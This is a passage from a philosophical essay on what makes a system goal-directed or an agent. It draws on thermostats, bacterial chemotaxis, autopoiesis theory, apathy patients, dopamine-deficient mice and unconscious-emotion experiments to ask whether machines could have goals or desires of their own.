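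Nagel therefore added a requirement that the variables controlling the system be independent of one another. Okasha finds this somewhat obscure, but Nagel's example of a steam engine's governor makes it clearer. The governor has weighted arms that spread as the engine speeds up, and their movement reduces the flow of steam. If someone disconnects the governor, the engine can run at any speed with the arms in any position, so the correction must come from how the parts are connected and not from a law of nature alone. Similarly, if someone cuts a thermostat's wire, the heater may be on or off at any temperature. The marble seems to have no such connection to cut, because gravity and the shape of the bowl determine which way it will roll.

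Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, replies that smashing the bowl breaks the connection just as thoroughly. He also describes pendulums that satisfy other versions of Nagel's requirement. One hangs from a rubber band whose length varies with the temperature, another hangs from a balloon, and a third has a steel bob with a magnet underneath. The pendulums involve more independent variables than the marble does, but none looks more goal-directed.

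Bedau concludes that value is the missing ingredient and that adding complexity cannot supply it. A woodpecker's search for grubs is good for the woodpecker, and a governor is good for the people who use the engine, but a marble's rolling need not be good for anyone. He imagines a creature with a marble and bowl inside its body as an organ of balance. The marble would roll exactly as before, but it would now have a function because the creature needs to keep its balance.

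Rosenblueth and colleagues could exclude the marble more simply. It is passive by their first question, since the energy it uses to roll down comes from whoever lifted it up the side. This seems right for the marble, but a candle flame burns its own fuel and straightens after a draught bends it, and it is no more plausible that the flame has a goal. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, quotes an earlier passage in which Nagel leaves open whether the distinction between goal-directed systems and others always has an objective basis. Nagel points out there that before Newton, people regarded even falling bodies as goal-directed.

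### Flint's optimising systems

In 2020, the AI alignment researcher Alex Flint proposed defining an optimising system as one that tends to move toward a small set of target states from a larger set of starting states, and keeps doing so despite disturbances. This definition includes the marble. It applies to the whole system, which in the thermostat's case means the room, heater and thermostat together, so nobody has to decide which part does the optimising.

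One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program runs, it still arrives at the same answer. A tree also qualifies, because it keeps growing toward its full size after losing a branch. Moving billiard balls don't qualify, because shifting one changes where they come to rest. A satellite doesn't either, because it stays in its new orbit after a push.

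On this view, the marble differs from an agent in degree. A marble in a valley can recover from a push, but a barrier halfway down the slope will stop it. A robot tasked with getting the marble to the bottom can lift it over the barrier, so the system with the robot withstands more kinds of disturbance. The thermostat falls between the two, probably nearer the marble, because it can compensate for an open window but not for a blown fuse.

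Many people will feel that this definition still lets in too much. *Defining optimization*, a discussion of such definitions, calls attractors like this "boring optimization" and suggests that people care about optimization because it is unusual, surprising or impressive. That may be true, but it would be odd if whether something is an agent depended on whether it surprises or impresses us. Dovetail, a group that studies the foundations of agency, says that agents differ from a ball rolling into a valley because they are "trying" to make the changes. Most people would surely say the same, but trying is what we wanted the definition to explain.

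Flint's definition also leaves out some cases. A program that finds the lowest point of a curve by algebra may get there in a single step, without homing in on it from different starting points. Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible has no target state, because she would always prefer to go faster. A machine might skillfully guard the position of the pieces on a chessboard but do nothing to restore it once someone knocked them over, so it would have a goal without any tendency to return to it.

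### Whose target it is

Flint suggests another measure that better separates the thermostat from the marble. A tiny change to the thermostat, such as a turn of the dial, gives it a new target, which it reaches as reliably as the old one. To change where the marble comes to rest, one would have to reshape the bowl. This is some reason to say that the thermostat contains a goal and the marble does not. But it hardly makes the goal the thermostat's own, since any visitor can replace it.

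Faults raise the same difficulty. Suppose the dial is at 20°C but the sensor reads 5°C too low, so the thermostat holds the room at 25°C. If we judge by behaviour alone, its goal is 25°C, since that is the temperature it keeps restoring, but its owner will say it is broken. Bedau points out more generally that if plasticity and persistence were enough for having a goal, malfunctioning systems would count as aiming at the wrong thing. To explain why 20°C is the right target, we have to mention the dial and what the owner meant by turning it, much as Taylor suspected.

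Some theories also set conditions on how an activity starts and ends. According to Okasha, the biologist Ernst Mayr thought that a goal-directed process must be started by an evolved program, and that feedback merely makes the process more precise. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, require a system to initiate an action in relation to a goal, to compensate for disturbances, and to end the action in a meaningful way, for instance by recognising success or coherently giving up. The thermostat clearly does the second of these, and arguably does the first whenever the room gets cold, but it never gives up. If the front door is wide open in January, it will run the heater until somebody intervenes.

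Feedback is enough for a system to correct itself toward a target without feeling, but it doesn't settle whose target it is. Even in living things, the cue for a response can differ from its benefit. Okasha discusses freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water each day, mainly in response to light, though the advantage of moving probably lies in something that goes with the light, such as avoiding predators. The plankton themselves benefit from their response, whereas a thermostat's response benefits the people in the room. This contrast is one reason some philosophers hold that only living things have goals of their own.

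## A bacterium swimming toward food

When *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, swims toward food, the bacterium itself benefits, as the plankton do from their daily movements. It is a single cell without a nervous system, and few researchers think it feels hunger or anything else, though a minority credit even single cells with some form of sentience. *Towards the Idea of Molecular Brains* discusses how a bacterium can memorise, learn and decide where to go. These words describe how the cell handles chemical signals and don't imply that it feels anything, since a spam filter also learns and decides.

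### Runs and tumbles

*E. coli* swims with a handful of flagella, rigid corkscrew-shaped filaments, each with a rotary motor at its base. A flow of protons across the cell membrane drives the motors, which turn about 100 times a second, according to *A Multi-Scale Approach to Modeling E. coli Chemotaxis*. When they all turn counterclockwise, the flagella form a bundle and push the cell forward in a fairly straight line, which biologists call a run. If a motor switches to clockwise, its flagellum leaves the bundle and the cell tumbles and ends up facing in a more or less random direction.

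With no chemical stimulus, an average run lasts about a second and covers 35 micrometres, and an average tumble lasts about a tenth of a second. *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria* gives these figures, along with a speed range of 20 to 60 micrometres a second. The cell can't swim straight for long, because surrounding molecules jostle it and can turn it by as much as 90 degrees in ten seconds. The result is a random walk. Based on how fast such cells spread through a liquid, one that swims for a minute will typically cover nearly 2 millimetres but end up about 0.4 millimetres from where it started.

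The bacterium moves without a prompt. Unlike the tethered flies' turns, its tumbles are more or less random, and its chance of tumbling hardly depends on how long ago it last tumbled. So the random switching of a molecular motor seems to be enough to initiate movement.

Chemotaxis is movement guided by chemicals. A torpedo can compare the noise on its two sides, but *Rhizobial Chemotaxis and Motility Systems at Work in the Soil* explains that a swimming bacterium is too small to compare concentrations across its own body. The bacterium instead compares them over time, and delays its next tumble if the concentration of an attractant is higher than it was a few seconds earlier.

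The cell can reach food this way without ever aiming at it. Suppose it swims along a line at 30 micrometres a second, and its runs average 1.5 seconds toward the source and 1 second away. Half its runs go the wrong way, but a typical pair takes it 45 micrometres forward and 30 back, a gain of 15 micrometres in about 2.7 seconds, including two tumbles.

### How the cell compares present with past

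The signal from the outside of the cell to the motor passes through a short chain of proteins, which *Escherichia coli Remodels the Chemotaxis Pathway for Swarming* sets out:

1. Receptors in the cell membrane bind molecules from outside. Their inner ends connect to an enzyme called CheA.
2. CheA attaches a phosphate group to itself and passes it on to a smaller protein, CheY.
3. CheY with a phosphate attached binds to the motor and switches it to clockwise, so the cell tumbles.
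4. Another enzyme, CheZ, removes the phosphate from CheY, which ends the tumble.

When an attractant binds to a receptor, it makes CheA less active. Less of the tumbling signal then reaches the motors, so the run continues.

The cell also has a short-term memory, which *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* traces to small chemical tags called methyl groups on the receptors. Without this memory, the cell would make long runs wherever attractant was plentiful, including runs away from the source. One enzyme, CheR, adds the tags, and another, CheB, removes them. After a rise in attractant, the receptors gain tags, which gradually restore CheA to its usual activity. Because the tagging lags a few seconds behind, the number of tags reflects the recent concentration, while the binding of attractant reflects the present one. CheA's activity depends on both, so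 in effect it measures the difference between them.

One or two equations can often describe the signalling that governs swimming, according to *Identification of the governing equation of stimulus-response data for run-and-tumble dynamics*, although some detailed models use as many as 158. A bare-bones version might look like this:

- tumble rate = usual rate − *k*(*c* − *m*)
- rate of change of *m* = (*c* − *m*)/*τ*

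Here *c* is the present concentration and *m* is the remembered one, both on a logarithmic scale, *k* is the cell's sensitivity, and *τ* is a few seconds. If *c* stays the same, *m* catches up and the tumble rate returns to normal. If *c* rises steadily by *g* per second, *m* lags *c* by a constant *gτ*, and the cell tumbles less often than normal for as long as the rise continues.

A real *E. coli* cell can respond to a change of about one part in a thousand in the number of its receptors that have something bound to them, according to *An Agent-Based Model of Signal Transduction in Bacterial Chemotaxis*. The review *Twists and turns* reports that most bacterial species tested detect very small percentage changes in concentration across backgrounds that differ by five or six orders of magnitude. Some models assume that the cell's memory resets whenever it tumbles, but Chatterjee, Azeredo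 da Silveira and Kafri (2011) point out in *Chemotaxis when Bacteria Remember* that experiments do not support this.

The bacterium steers by feedback, as the torpedo does. Nothing in the chain represents where a run will end, so the cell does not choose by predicted results. An engineer could fit a toy boat with a chemical sensor and a controller that follows the two equations above, and the boat would move up a gradient in much the same way. If the bacterium pursues food in a sense that the boat does not, steering alone cannot explain the difference.

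### Metabolism and need

A likelier explanation is that the bacterium's survival depends on its steering. If it never finds food, it eventually dies and breaks down, whereas a thermostat that fails to control the temperature leaves people cold but continues to exist.

The philosopher Hans Jonas built an account of organisms on this fact. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, quote a 1968 essay in which he says of metabolism that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal." An organism, unlike a stone, persists only if it keeps taking in material and rebuilding itself. Jonas also thought that an artefact has an identity only because people give it one. We decide whether a clock's case is part of the clock, but an organism sets its own boundary by maintaining it.

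Barandiaran and his co-authors add that if every agent needed an observer to mark it off from its surroundings, the observer would need another observer, and so on forever. This shows at most that some agents must mark themselves off, since the regress stops at the first one that does. The argument doesn't rule out that a thing people mark off could also act.

In the 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed the theory of autopoiesis, which describes living things as systems that continually produce their own parts. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) describes how the parts of this process depend on each other in a free-living cell. Metabolism makes proteins, fats and the building blocks of genetic material. The proteins fold into working shapes only under the right internal conditions. The membrane and its transport proteins,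 also products of metabolism, maintain those conditions by controlling what enters and leaves.

Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) describe later work in this tradition as extending the original theory, and perhaps departing from it. An important step was *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (Di Paolo, 2005), which argued that the theory needs self-regulation as well as self-production. Self-production is all or nothing. A slowly starving cell still produces itself, so self-production alone can't explain how it is doing worse than a well-fed one. A cell can treat some conditions as worse than others only if it can detect that it is heading for breakdown and act in time to prevent it. In Di Paolo's account, an action therefore begins when the system senses a bad tendency and a mechanism switches on, and ends when the tendency reverses and the mechanism switches off.

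### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran and colleagues combine these ideas in a definition with three conditions. An agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings as an individual, be an active source of its interactions with them, and regulate this activity by its own norms. They consider the conditions jointly sufficient and test them on cases in which one or more is missing.

| Case | Marks itself off? | Active source? | Own norm? |
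|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the cell benefits |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bacterium whose steering depends on its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second condition was the hardest for them to define. They could not define it by who supplies the energy, because a gliding bird is acting even though the wind supplies nearly all of it. They also could not rely on statistical measures of influence, since a woman diving off a cliff and a woman falling off it move through the air in almost the same way. The diver, however, changed her relation to her surroundings by pushing off. They therefore require only that an agent sometimes change the conditions of its own exchange with the environment.

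A thermostat alters its exchange with the room, but it fails the other conditions. Its parts do not produce one another, and its norm, the target temperature, comes from the person who sets it.

Jaeger applies similar reasoning to computers and reaches a much stronger conclusion, that an algorithm acts on behalf of an agent or does not act at all. He allows that algorithms can have purposes, select among tasks without human intervention, and contain models of the world. But he holds that their goals always come from outside, whereas an organism's first goal, to go on existing, comes from its own organisation. He argues that putting the software into a robot would not change this, because digital computers keep software separate from hardware, while in a cell the molecules that read the genetic code are themselves products of that reading. He concedes that programs can simulate self-production,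 but doubts that a simulation could capture everything a living system does.

One can accept much of this without accepting the step from "on behalf of" to "does not act". A courier who delivers parcels on behalf of a company still acts. Jaeger could reasonably reply that she first has to adopt the company's goal, which takes goals of her own. But this reply assumes that nothing can pursue a borrowed goal unless it also has one of its own, and that assumption needs an argument.

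### A candle flame

A flame keeps itself going, but nobody thinks it is pursuing wax. Its heat melts the wax, the liquid climbs the wick and turns to vapour, and the burning vapour supplies more heat. If any of these processes stops, the others soon stop too.

Jaeger replies that organisms, unlike flames, use energy to build structures that channel further processes and help keep the organism running. A flame makes no wick or membrane. It also fails Di Paolo's requirement, because nothing in it detects that the wax is low and responds.

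These replies work, but they change what the argument rests on. The flame can cease to exist, so that possibility alone is not enough to give a thing goals. The flame lacks regulation, which a thermostat has. The bacterium is special because it can cease to exist and has regulation that helps keep it in existence.

A critic may still ask why ceasing to exist should be *bad for* something that feels nothing. Barrett asks a version of this question about the whole tradition: does it restore real purpose to biology, or only explain the appearance of purpose in a more sophisticated way? The defender can reply that the failure at least doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, since the cell falls apart whether or not anyone observes it. This answers the worry that we merely project norms onto bacteria, but it does not quite show that the cell has an interest in not falling apart.

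### Steering by need and steering by sensor

The argument also assumes that the bacterium steers according to its needs. In *E. coli* the connection is looser than one might expect. Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo recount the evidence in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (2010). In 1969 the biologist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* is attracted to some chemicals it cannot metabolise, but not to others that it metabolises extensively. Some mutants could still metabolise a chemical but no longer swam toward it. Adler concluded that metabolising a chemical was neither necessary nor sufficient for attraction. On this view the cell follows its receptors regardless of the state of its metabolism, and a cell that swims toward a useless chemical resembles a thermostat with a faulty sensor.

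Adler found no attraction to glycerol in *E. coli*, but Zhulin and colleagues later saw the bacteria swim toward it at similar levels. Their responses to oxygen and some other substances also appear to depend on metabolism. The evidence is clearer in another species, *Azospirillum brasilense*. When researchers block its metabolism of one attractant, it stops swimming toward that attractant but not toward others. *E. coli* may well use both steering that depends on metabolism and steering that doesn't, a possibility that *Bacterial Chemotaxis* also raises.

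Egbert and colleagues went on to simulate a cell with no specialised sensors. Its metabolism is a single reaction in which a catalyst uses material and energy to make more of itself, and its chance of tumbling rises with the amount of catalyst. The cell tumbles more or less on the spot where resources are rich. Where they are poor, the catalyst breaks down faster than the reaction replaces it, so the cell runs. Metabolism alone can therefore steer a cell, at least in principle. The researchers were not trying to show that any real bacterium works exactly this way.

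The agent in Barandiaran and colleagues' table is a bacterium whose steering depends on metabolism. In a footnote, they say that a subsystem that regulates by a fixed norm, regardless of the agent's current state, acts on the agent like an outside constraint. By that standard, the steering Adler described would act on the cell much as a thermostat would. Their formal definition is more lenient, requiring only that the regulation help maintain some of the processes that make up the system. They leave the status of reflexes open.

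The lenient reading seems better. A child who reaches for a sweet made with saccharin is acting, even though her body can't use saccharin as food. But if an action can count as a search for food when it won't yield any, we need something other than the agent's present metabolism to explain why food is the goal, and the obvious candidate is history.

### Functions from selection or training

*Predicted Auxiliary Navigation Mechanism of Peritrichously Flagellated Chemotactic Bacteria* notes that bacteria grow faster in patchy surroundings if they follow nutrients. Natural selection therefore gives us a reason to say that the function of the receptors and CheY is to bring the cell to food, even when they bring it to something useless. Ruth Millikan uses this kind of function to explain desire.

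History also explains cases that are awkward for the argument from self-maintenance. Jaeger calls staying alive the primary goal of any organism, but admits that some organisms sacrifice themselves. He explains most such cases by the benefit to their offspring and other relatives. This explanation relies on selection, and it implies that an organism can pursue something other than its own survival.

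If selection can give a bacterium's parts their functions, training might do the same for a machine's parts. Training repeatedly adjusts a program and keeps the adjustments that score well. A component might then exist in its present form because of what it does, even though no programmer wrote it or knew what it was for. It would have a function in roughly Millikan's sense without being alive.

However, something can have a function without having a goal of its own. Selection gave the heart the function of pumping blood, which serves the animal, but nobody thinks the heart itself has a goal. A defender of the argument from life can likewise say that a trained component serves the people who chose how to score it. That may be true of many trained systems, but the argument now depends on who benefits rather than on whether a programmer wrote the goal by hand.

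### Machines that must keep themselves intact

In 2019, the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building machines that must keep themselves intact. Such a machine would be directly relevant to the argument because it would depend on its own success without being alive.

It matters how a machine depends on recharging. A robot vacuum cleaner that runs flat before it reaches its dock has failed, but its owner can carry it there and it will start again as before. A bacterium that starves to death cannot be restarted. Suppose an engineer changes the robot so that a flat battery permanently erases its memory. Failure now does irreversible damage, but it would be strange if an afternoon's work had given the robot goals of its own. The engineer has added the danger to a machine whose motors, wheels and casing would last well without it.

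This robot lacks the network of processes that Barandiaran and colleagues require. Each process in the network must depend on at least one other and enable at least one other, so that any process would tend to run down if it were cut off from the rest. A machine that constantly repaired its own working parts, and obtained the energy and materials to do so, would come much closer, provided it did this physically and not just in simulation. Nothing inside Egbert's simulated cell needs real energy or materials, although the computer that runs it needs electricity.

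Such a machine might be alive, if living just means producing and maintaining oneself, but the definition does not require metabolism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents metabolism as a requirement of the view, yet Barandiaran and colleagues say explicitly that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. The network could consist of patterns of brain activity or even social habits, and its norms could concern maintaining them. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, likewise notes that the three conditions do not mention being alive. So Jaeger and Barandiaran begin from similar biology but disagree about how much of it an agent needs.

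### Action, own goals and something at stake

The argument from self-maintenance is weakest when it is used to show that action requires life. Its best premise is that actions, unlike tremors, can succeed or fail. Actions therefore need a standard of success, but someone else can set it, as someone else decides which door is the right one for the courier's parcel. The argument excludes machines only if the standard must be the system's own, and someone who thinks a homing torpedo acts in a minimal way will reject that requirement.

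Self-maintenance works better as an account of what makes a goal an agent's own. We can explain why a thermostat's target is right only by referring to its owner, but we can explain why food is right for *E. coli* by referring only to the bacterium, or at least to its ancestors. Still, this only shows that self-maintenance is one way to have a goal of one's own. To show that it is the only way, we would have to rule out selection, training and self-sustaining habits.

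The argument is most convincing about having something at stake, because a bacterium's mistakes can harm it and a thermostat's can't harm the thermostat. But life may not be the only source of stakes. Galen Strawson imagines beings who feel but have no disposition to act. Whether they were in pain would matter to them, regardless of what kept them in existence.

### Seth on life and consciousness

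The neuroscientist Anil Seth also thinks life matters, but for a different reason. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, he separates intelligence, which is mainly about doing, from consciousness, which is mainly about being. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals by flexible means, and he accepts that AI systems arguably have some of it already, but he doubts that they feel anything.

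Seth's argument starts from the theory that the brain works by constantly predicting its sensory signals and correcting the predictions. Some of these predictions concern the body's condition, such as its heart rate and blood oxygen, and help keep that condition within safe limits. He suggests that emotions and moods are how this regulation feels from the inside, which would explain why they present things as going well or badly. The regulation extends down to the metabolism of each cell, where he thinks the process is probably inseparable from the living material. He cites research on neurons that apparently fire to clear waste from their own metabolism. A silicon replacement would need its own metabolism to do the same job.

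Seth says he has no conclusive argument for this view and calls it a minority position. His view does not rule out a machine that pursues goals, but it implies that such a machine would probably feel nothing. It also does not imply that *E. coli* feels anything, because he treats the properties of life as necessary for consciousness but not necessarily sufficient. He thinks we should worry less about new language models becoming conscious by accident than about cerebral organoids, small brain-like structures grown from human stem cells.

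## Patients and mice that have lost the drive to act

A living thing can have much at stake and still do nothing. Some people with damage to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help select and start movements, sit quietly in one place all day. They can walk and talk, and often do when prompted, but they rarely start anything themselves. In healthy people, the ability to act, the drive to act and feelings about acting usually occur together, so it is hard to tell how much each one matters. Brain damage and laboratory experiments can separate them, though seldom cleanly.

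### Auto-activation deficit

The French neurologist Dominique Laplane and his colleagues described this condition in the 1980s. Three of their early patients had recovered from toxic brain damage and had normal intelligence and little or no trouble moving, but they did almost nothing unless someone stimulated them. Laplane called the condition loss of psychic self-activation, and neurologists also call it auto-activation deficit.

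*Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* describes patients who move and speak far less of their own accord, lose interest in what used to motivate them, and show little emotion. They also report a "mental emptiness", so their inactivity apparently extends to thinking. Outside stimulation temporarily reverses all of this. A patient who has been silent all morning might answer a question sensibly and then fall silent again. Turing similarly compared a machine to a piano string, which sounds when struck and then goes quiet.

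These patients are alive and conscious, and going without food would harm them as much as it would harm anyone else. So even if an engineer could give an idle computer life, consciousness and something to lose, it still might not start any action.

It is less clear what the patients lack. In 2006 the neurologists Richard Levy and Bruno Dubois defined apathy as a reduction in the purposeful behaviour that people start themselves, and argued that it can have several causes. Some patients fail to connect emotions with what they are doing, and others can't plan. In auto-activation deficit, the most severe form, patients have trouble starting thoughts or actions without an outside prompt.

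These causes can be hard to tell apart. *Exploration Deficits Under Ecological Conditions as a Marker of Apathy* describes people with a form of frontotemporal dementia in a room stocked with each person's favourite food, drinks, music and magazines. The favourites did not prompt them to explore the room. They may no longer have valued these things, or they may still have valued them but been unable to turn that value into action. The researchers understand auto-activation deficit as the second problem. A patient who had it would still have the desire but would look just as inactive.

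What patients say gives a little evidence of whether they still have desires. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* discusses people who talk about their plans and often know what they want to do, yet lack the drive to start. It seems natural to say that they have desires that don't lead to action. This is harder to say of Laplane's patients, because someone whose mind really is empty has no plans to talk about.

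The evidence has several weaknesses. Initiative and emotion usually decline together in these patients, so we can't tell from these cases whether dulled feeling causes the inactivity or the same damage causes both. A patient may also feel more than her face shows. The damage often affects other abilities, too. *Disrupted Auto-Activation, Dysexecutive and Confabulating Syndrome* (De Witte, Engelborghs and colleagues, 2008) describes a patient who had a stroke on both sides of the thalamus and in part of the basal ganglia. The patient lost initiative, had trouble with planning and control, and confabulated, producing false memories without intending to deceive. Confabulation makes a patient's reports about her own mind less reliable.

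The loss of self-started activity is not always complete, since some patients develop repetitive behaviour that resembles compulsions. These cases are good evidence that people can lose the ability to start actions on their own while still being able to act, but they are much weaker evidence about whether wanting requires feeling.

### Mice that cannot make dopamine

Experiments on mice allow more control. In 1995, Qun-Yong Zhou and Richard Palmiter reported on mice that could not make dopamine, a chemical messenger that the basal ganglia depend on. They had disabled the gene for tyrosine hydroxylase, the enzyme that makes dopamine's precursor, L-dopa. The body also makes noradrenaline, another messenger, from dopamine. *Long-Term Memory for Pavlovian Fear Conditioning Requires Dopamine in the Nucleus Accumbens* explains that these mice carry a working copy of the gene in a different place,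 which lets them produce noradrenaline normally.

The mice seem normal at birth but gradually move and eat less, and die at about three weeks. The review *Reward circuitry dysfunction in psychiatric and neurodevelopmental disorders and genetic syndromes* reports that they feed normally and survive if L-dopa restores a tenth of the normal dopamine level in the striatum, the main input region of the basal ganglia. Laboratories keep the mice alive with daily injections from about the tenth day. Gene therapy that restores the missing enzyme also restores feeding, and some treated mice then eat enough without further injections.

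*Pharmacological Modulation of Dopamine Receptor D2-Mediated Transmission Alters the Metabolic Phenotype* gives the usual interpretation that mice without dopamine starve because they don't start eating. If so, they resemble Laplane's patients, except that a spoken request can't prompt the mice to eat.

*Light/dark phase-dependent spontaneous activity is maintained in dopamine-deficient mice*, a later study, concluded, however, that the mice had not lost their motivation to eat. The researchers recorded them during the first six hours of darkness, when mice are normally active. Even 72 hours after their last dose of L-dopa, the mice started about as many bouts of feeding as ordinary mice, and the bouts lasted about as long, but they ate much less food. They had trouble with hard pellets, so the researchers gave them a soft gel, and they ate some of it. Dopamine-deficient mice can also be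 hyperactive, and *Therapeutic Effects of Quetiapine and 5-HT1A Receptor Agonism on Hyperactivity* is about treating them for this.

A mouse that repeatedly goes to its food but eats little seems to have more trouble with eating than with wanting food. The 1995 result still shows that mice need dopamine to feed themselves, but the evidence it gives that dopamine supplies the desire is weaker than it first appears.

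### "Wanting" and "liking"

If the mice did lose some of their desire for food, a simple explanation would be that they no longer enjoyed it. In the 1980s most researchers thought dopamine's role in reward was to produce pleasure. The psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge thought so too, as they recall in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*. But the theory was hard to reconcile with addiction. Repeated drug use can make the dopamine system more sensitive, so if dopamine produced pleasure, addicts should have enjoyed their drugs more and been satisfied with less, and nobody thought this described them.

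Berridge's experiments on taste changed their minds. An animal's food intake is a poor measure of its pleasure, because the animal must first approach the food and decide to eat it. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* explains how the taste reactivity test avoids this problem. Researchers put a liquid directly into a rat's mouth and record its facial reactions. Rats lick rhythmically in response to sweet tastes and gape in response to bitter ones, whether or not they would have sought either.

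Destroying dopamine pathways makes rats much less inclined to seek and eat food, yet they still react to sweetness as if they liked it. According to *Mechanisms of Body Weight Fluctuations in Parkinson's Disease*, depleting dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum important for motivation, does not blunt rats' response to pleasant food. Mice like Zhou and Palmiter's also still clearly prefer sugar solution to water.

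Berridge and Robinson therefore distinguish "liking", the immediate reaction to a reward, from "wanting", the pull that a reward or a cue for it exerts. They use quotation marks because they don't mean wanting in the ordinary sense, which involves a goal the person could state. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* explains that "wanting" can be conscious or unconscious and need not be pleasant. Berridge and Robinson think that in addiction "wanting" grows but "liking" doesn't grow to match, so a person can be drawn to a drug she no longer much enjoys.

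This is a serious problem for the view that pleasure drives every action. It is less of a problem for the view that every action needs some feeling, because an addict's craving is a feeling, and often a horrible one.

*Food reward in the obese and after weight loss* notes that rats without a working forebrain, and infants born without most of theirs, make the same sort of faces at sweet tastes. Berridge and Robinson therefore treat these "liking" faces as signs of an implicit reaction, which may or may not come with felt pleasure. The experiments separate a reaction to food from the pursuit of food, and it takes further argument to show that the reaction in a depleted rat is a feeling.

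Researchers also disagree about what dopamine does. *Putting desire on a budget* describes work by John Salamone, who found that changing dopamine levels alters how hard animals will work for the food they prefer, but not which food they prefer when food is freely available. On this account, an animal short of dopamine may want the preferred food as much as before but be less willing to work for it.

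*The Addict in Us all* argues that dopamine has two roles, triggering desires in the moment and forming lasting ones. If researchers stimulate a rat's dopamine system while the rat eats a particular food, it will want that food later, even when its dopamine is back to normal. A finding that dopamine "causes wanting" could reflect either role.

### Unseen faces and a fruit drink

Rats can't tell us what they feel, so Berridge also worked with people. In *What is an unconscious emotion*, Berridge and Winkielman (2003) argued that a person can act on a positive or negative reaction without being aware of having it. They were disputing a tradition, going back to William James, that treats emotional reactions as conscious by nature.

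In *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior* (2005), Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger tested this on 39 undergraduates. The students rated their thirst and then judged whether each of a series of neutral faces was male or female. Just before each neutral face, the screen showed another face for 16 milliseconds. In the first set of eight trials this hidden face was always neutral, and in the next set it was happy for some students, neutral for others and angry for the rest. When the researchers later asked which of two faces had flashed up, the students were right 51.6 percent of the time, no better than guessing.

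After each set, the students rated their mood and poured themselves as much of an unfamiliar lemon-lime drink as they wanted. A hidden scale measured how much they poured and drank. The table gives the researchers' estimates for thirsty students, meaning those whose thirst was one standard deviation above average.

| | Angry faces | Neutral faces | Happy faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poured | 37 ml | 58 ml | 79 ml |
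| Drank | 12 ml | 29 ml | 46 ml |
| Mood, from −5 to 5 | 2.34 | 2.02 | 1.70 |

Thirsty students drank nearly four times as much after being shown happy faces as after angry ones. Their reported mood was, if anything, worse after the happy faces, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The faces had no reliable effect on students who weren't thirsty.

In a second study, 29 students took a single sip of a drink. The thirsty ones who rated it straight away would have paid 38 cents for a can after happy faces and 10 cents after angry ones. Their answers to twenty questions about their current feelings, such as whether they were excited, irritable or afraid, showed no corresponding change.

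The samples were small and the effects fragile. When the researchers reversed the expressions in another set of trials, they found nothing significant in either study. They also acknowledged that failing to detect a change in mood does not prove there was none. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett goes further in *Affective realism*, a note to her book *How Emotions Are Made*, where she calls "unconscious affect" a misnomer. She thinks people feel such reactions but don't know where they come from or what they influence. If she is right, the mood ratings should in principle have detected these feelings, but a few numbers on a questionnaire may be too crude a measure.

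*Influence of Suboptimally and Optimally Presented Affective Pictures and Words* (Winkielman and Gogolushko, 2018) reports a follow-up from the same laboratory. In the first experiment, 50 students drank more after happy faces than after angry ones, and thirst again strengthened the effect. The difference in the amount poured, taken alone, fell short of significance. The effect did not differ significantly between faces shown for 10 milliseconds and faces shown for 200, so it isn't clear that hiding the faces mattered.

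Emotional words tended to have the opposite effect, and thirsty students drank less after positive words than after negative ones. In a second experiment, with 48 students and fully visible pictures of things such as dogs and guns, pleasant pictures also increased drinking, but this time thirst made no significant difference. Winkielman and Gogolushko call any conclusion about unconscious emotion from this procedure "tentative", which seems right, because the follow-up is better evidence for a link between pictures and drinking than for an unfelt emotion behind it.

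Even if we accept the 2005 results, they don't quite show desire without feeling. The effect appeared in people who said they were thirsty, so they probably already felt a desire that the faces could strengthen or weaken. In the second study, thirsty students also said they wanted more of the drink after happy faces, about half a cup rather than a sip or two. Their conscious wanting may well have changed, even though their moods seem not to have.

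A more general limit is that the students were awake and chose to pick up the pitcher. A practised typist doesn't attend to her fingers, but that doesn't mean she could type in a coma. Similarly, unfelt reactions may move a person only because the person's brain is conscious in other respects. This evidence weakens the assumption that motivation and feeling always rise and fall together, but it leaves open whether a system that has never felt anything could want something.

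### Radioman

Since the experiments leave this open, some philosophers ask what we would say about a person who was motivated without any feeling. Warren Quinn imagined a man with a strange disposition to turn on any radio he sees is off. He isn't trying to hear anything, such as music or news. Smithies and Weiss (2019), in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, add that he feels no attraction to turning radios on. Still, his behavior isn't a reflex, because he will go into a room if he thinks there are radios inside, but not if he thinks they are wired to explosives.

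Smithies and Weiss think radioman has no reason to turn on radios. Their argument relies on the principle that a person has a reason to do something only if it would be rational for her, on reflection, to believe that she has one. When radioman reflects, he can see from his behaviour that he is disposed to turn on radios, but he finds nothing in favour of doing it, because merely being disposed to do something doesn't count in its favour. Someone who felt drawn to turning on radios would find something in its favour, because the feeling itself presents the act in a positive light.

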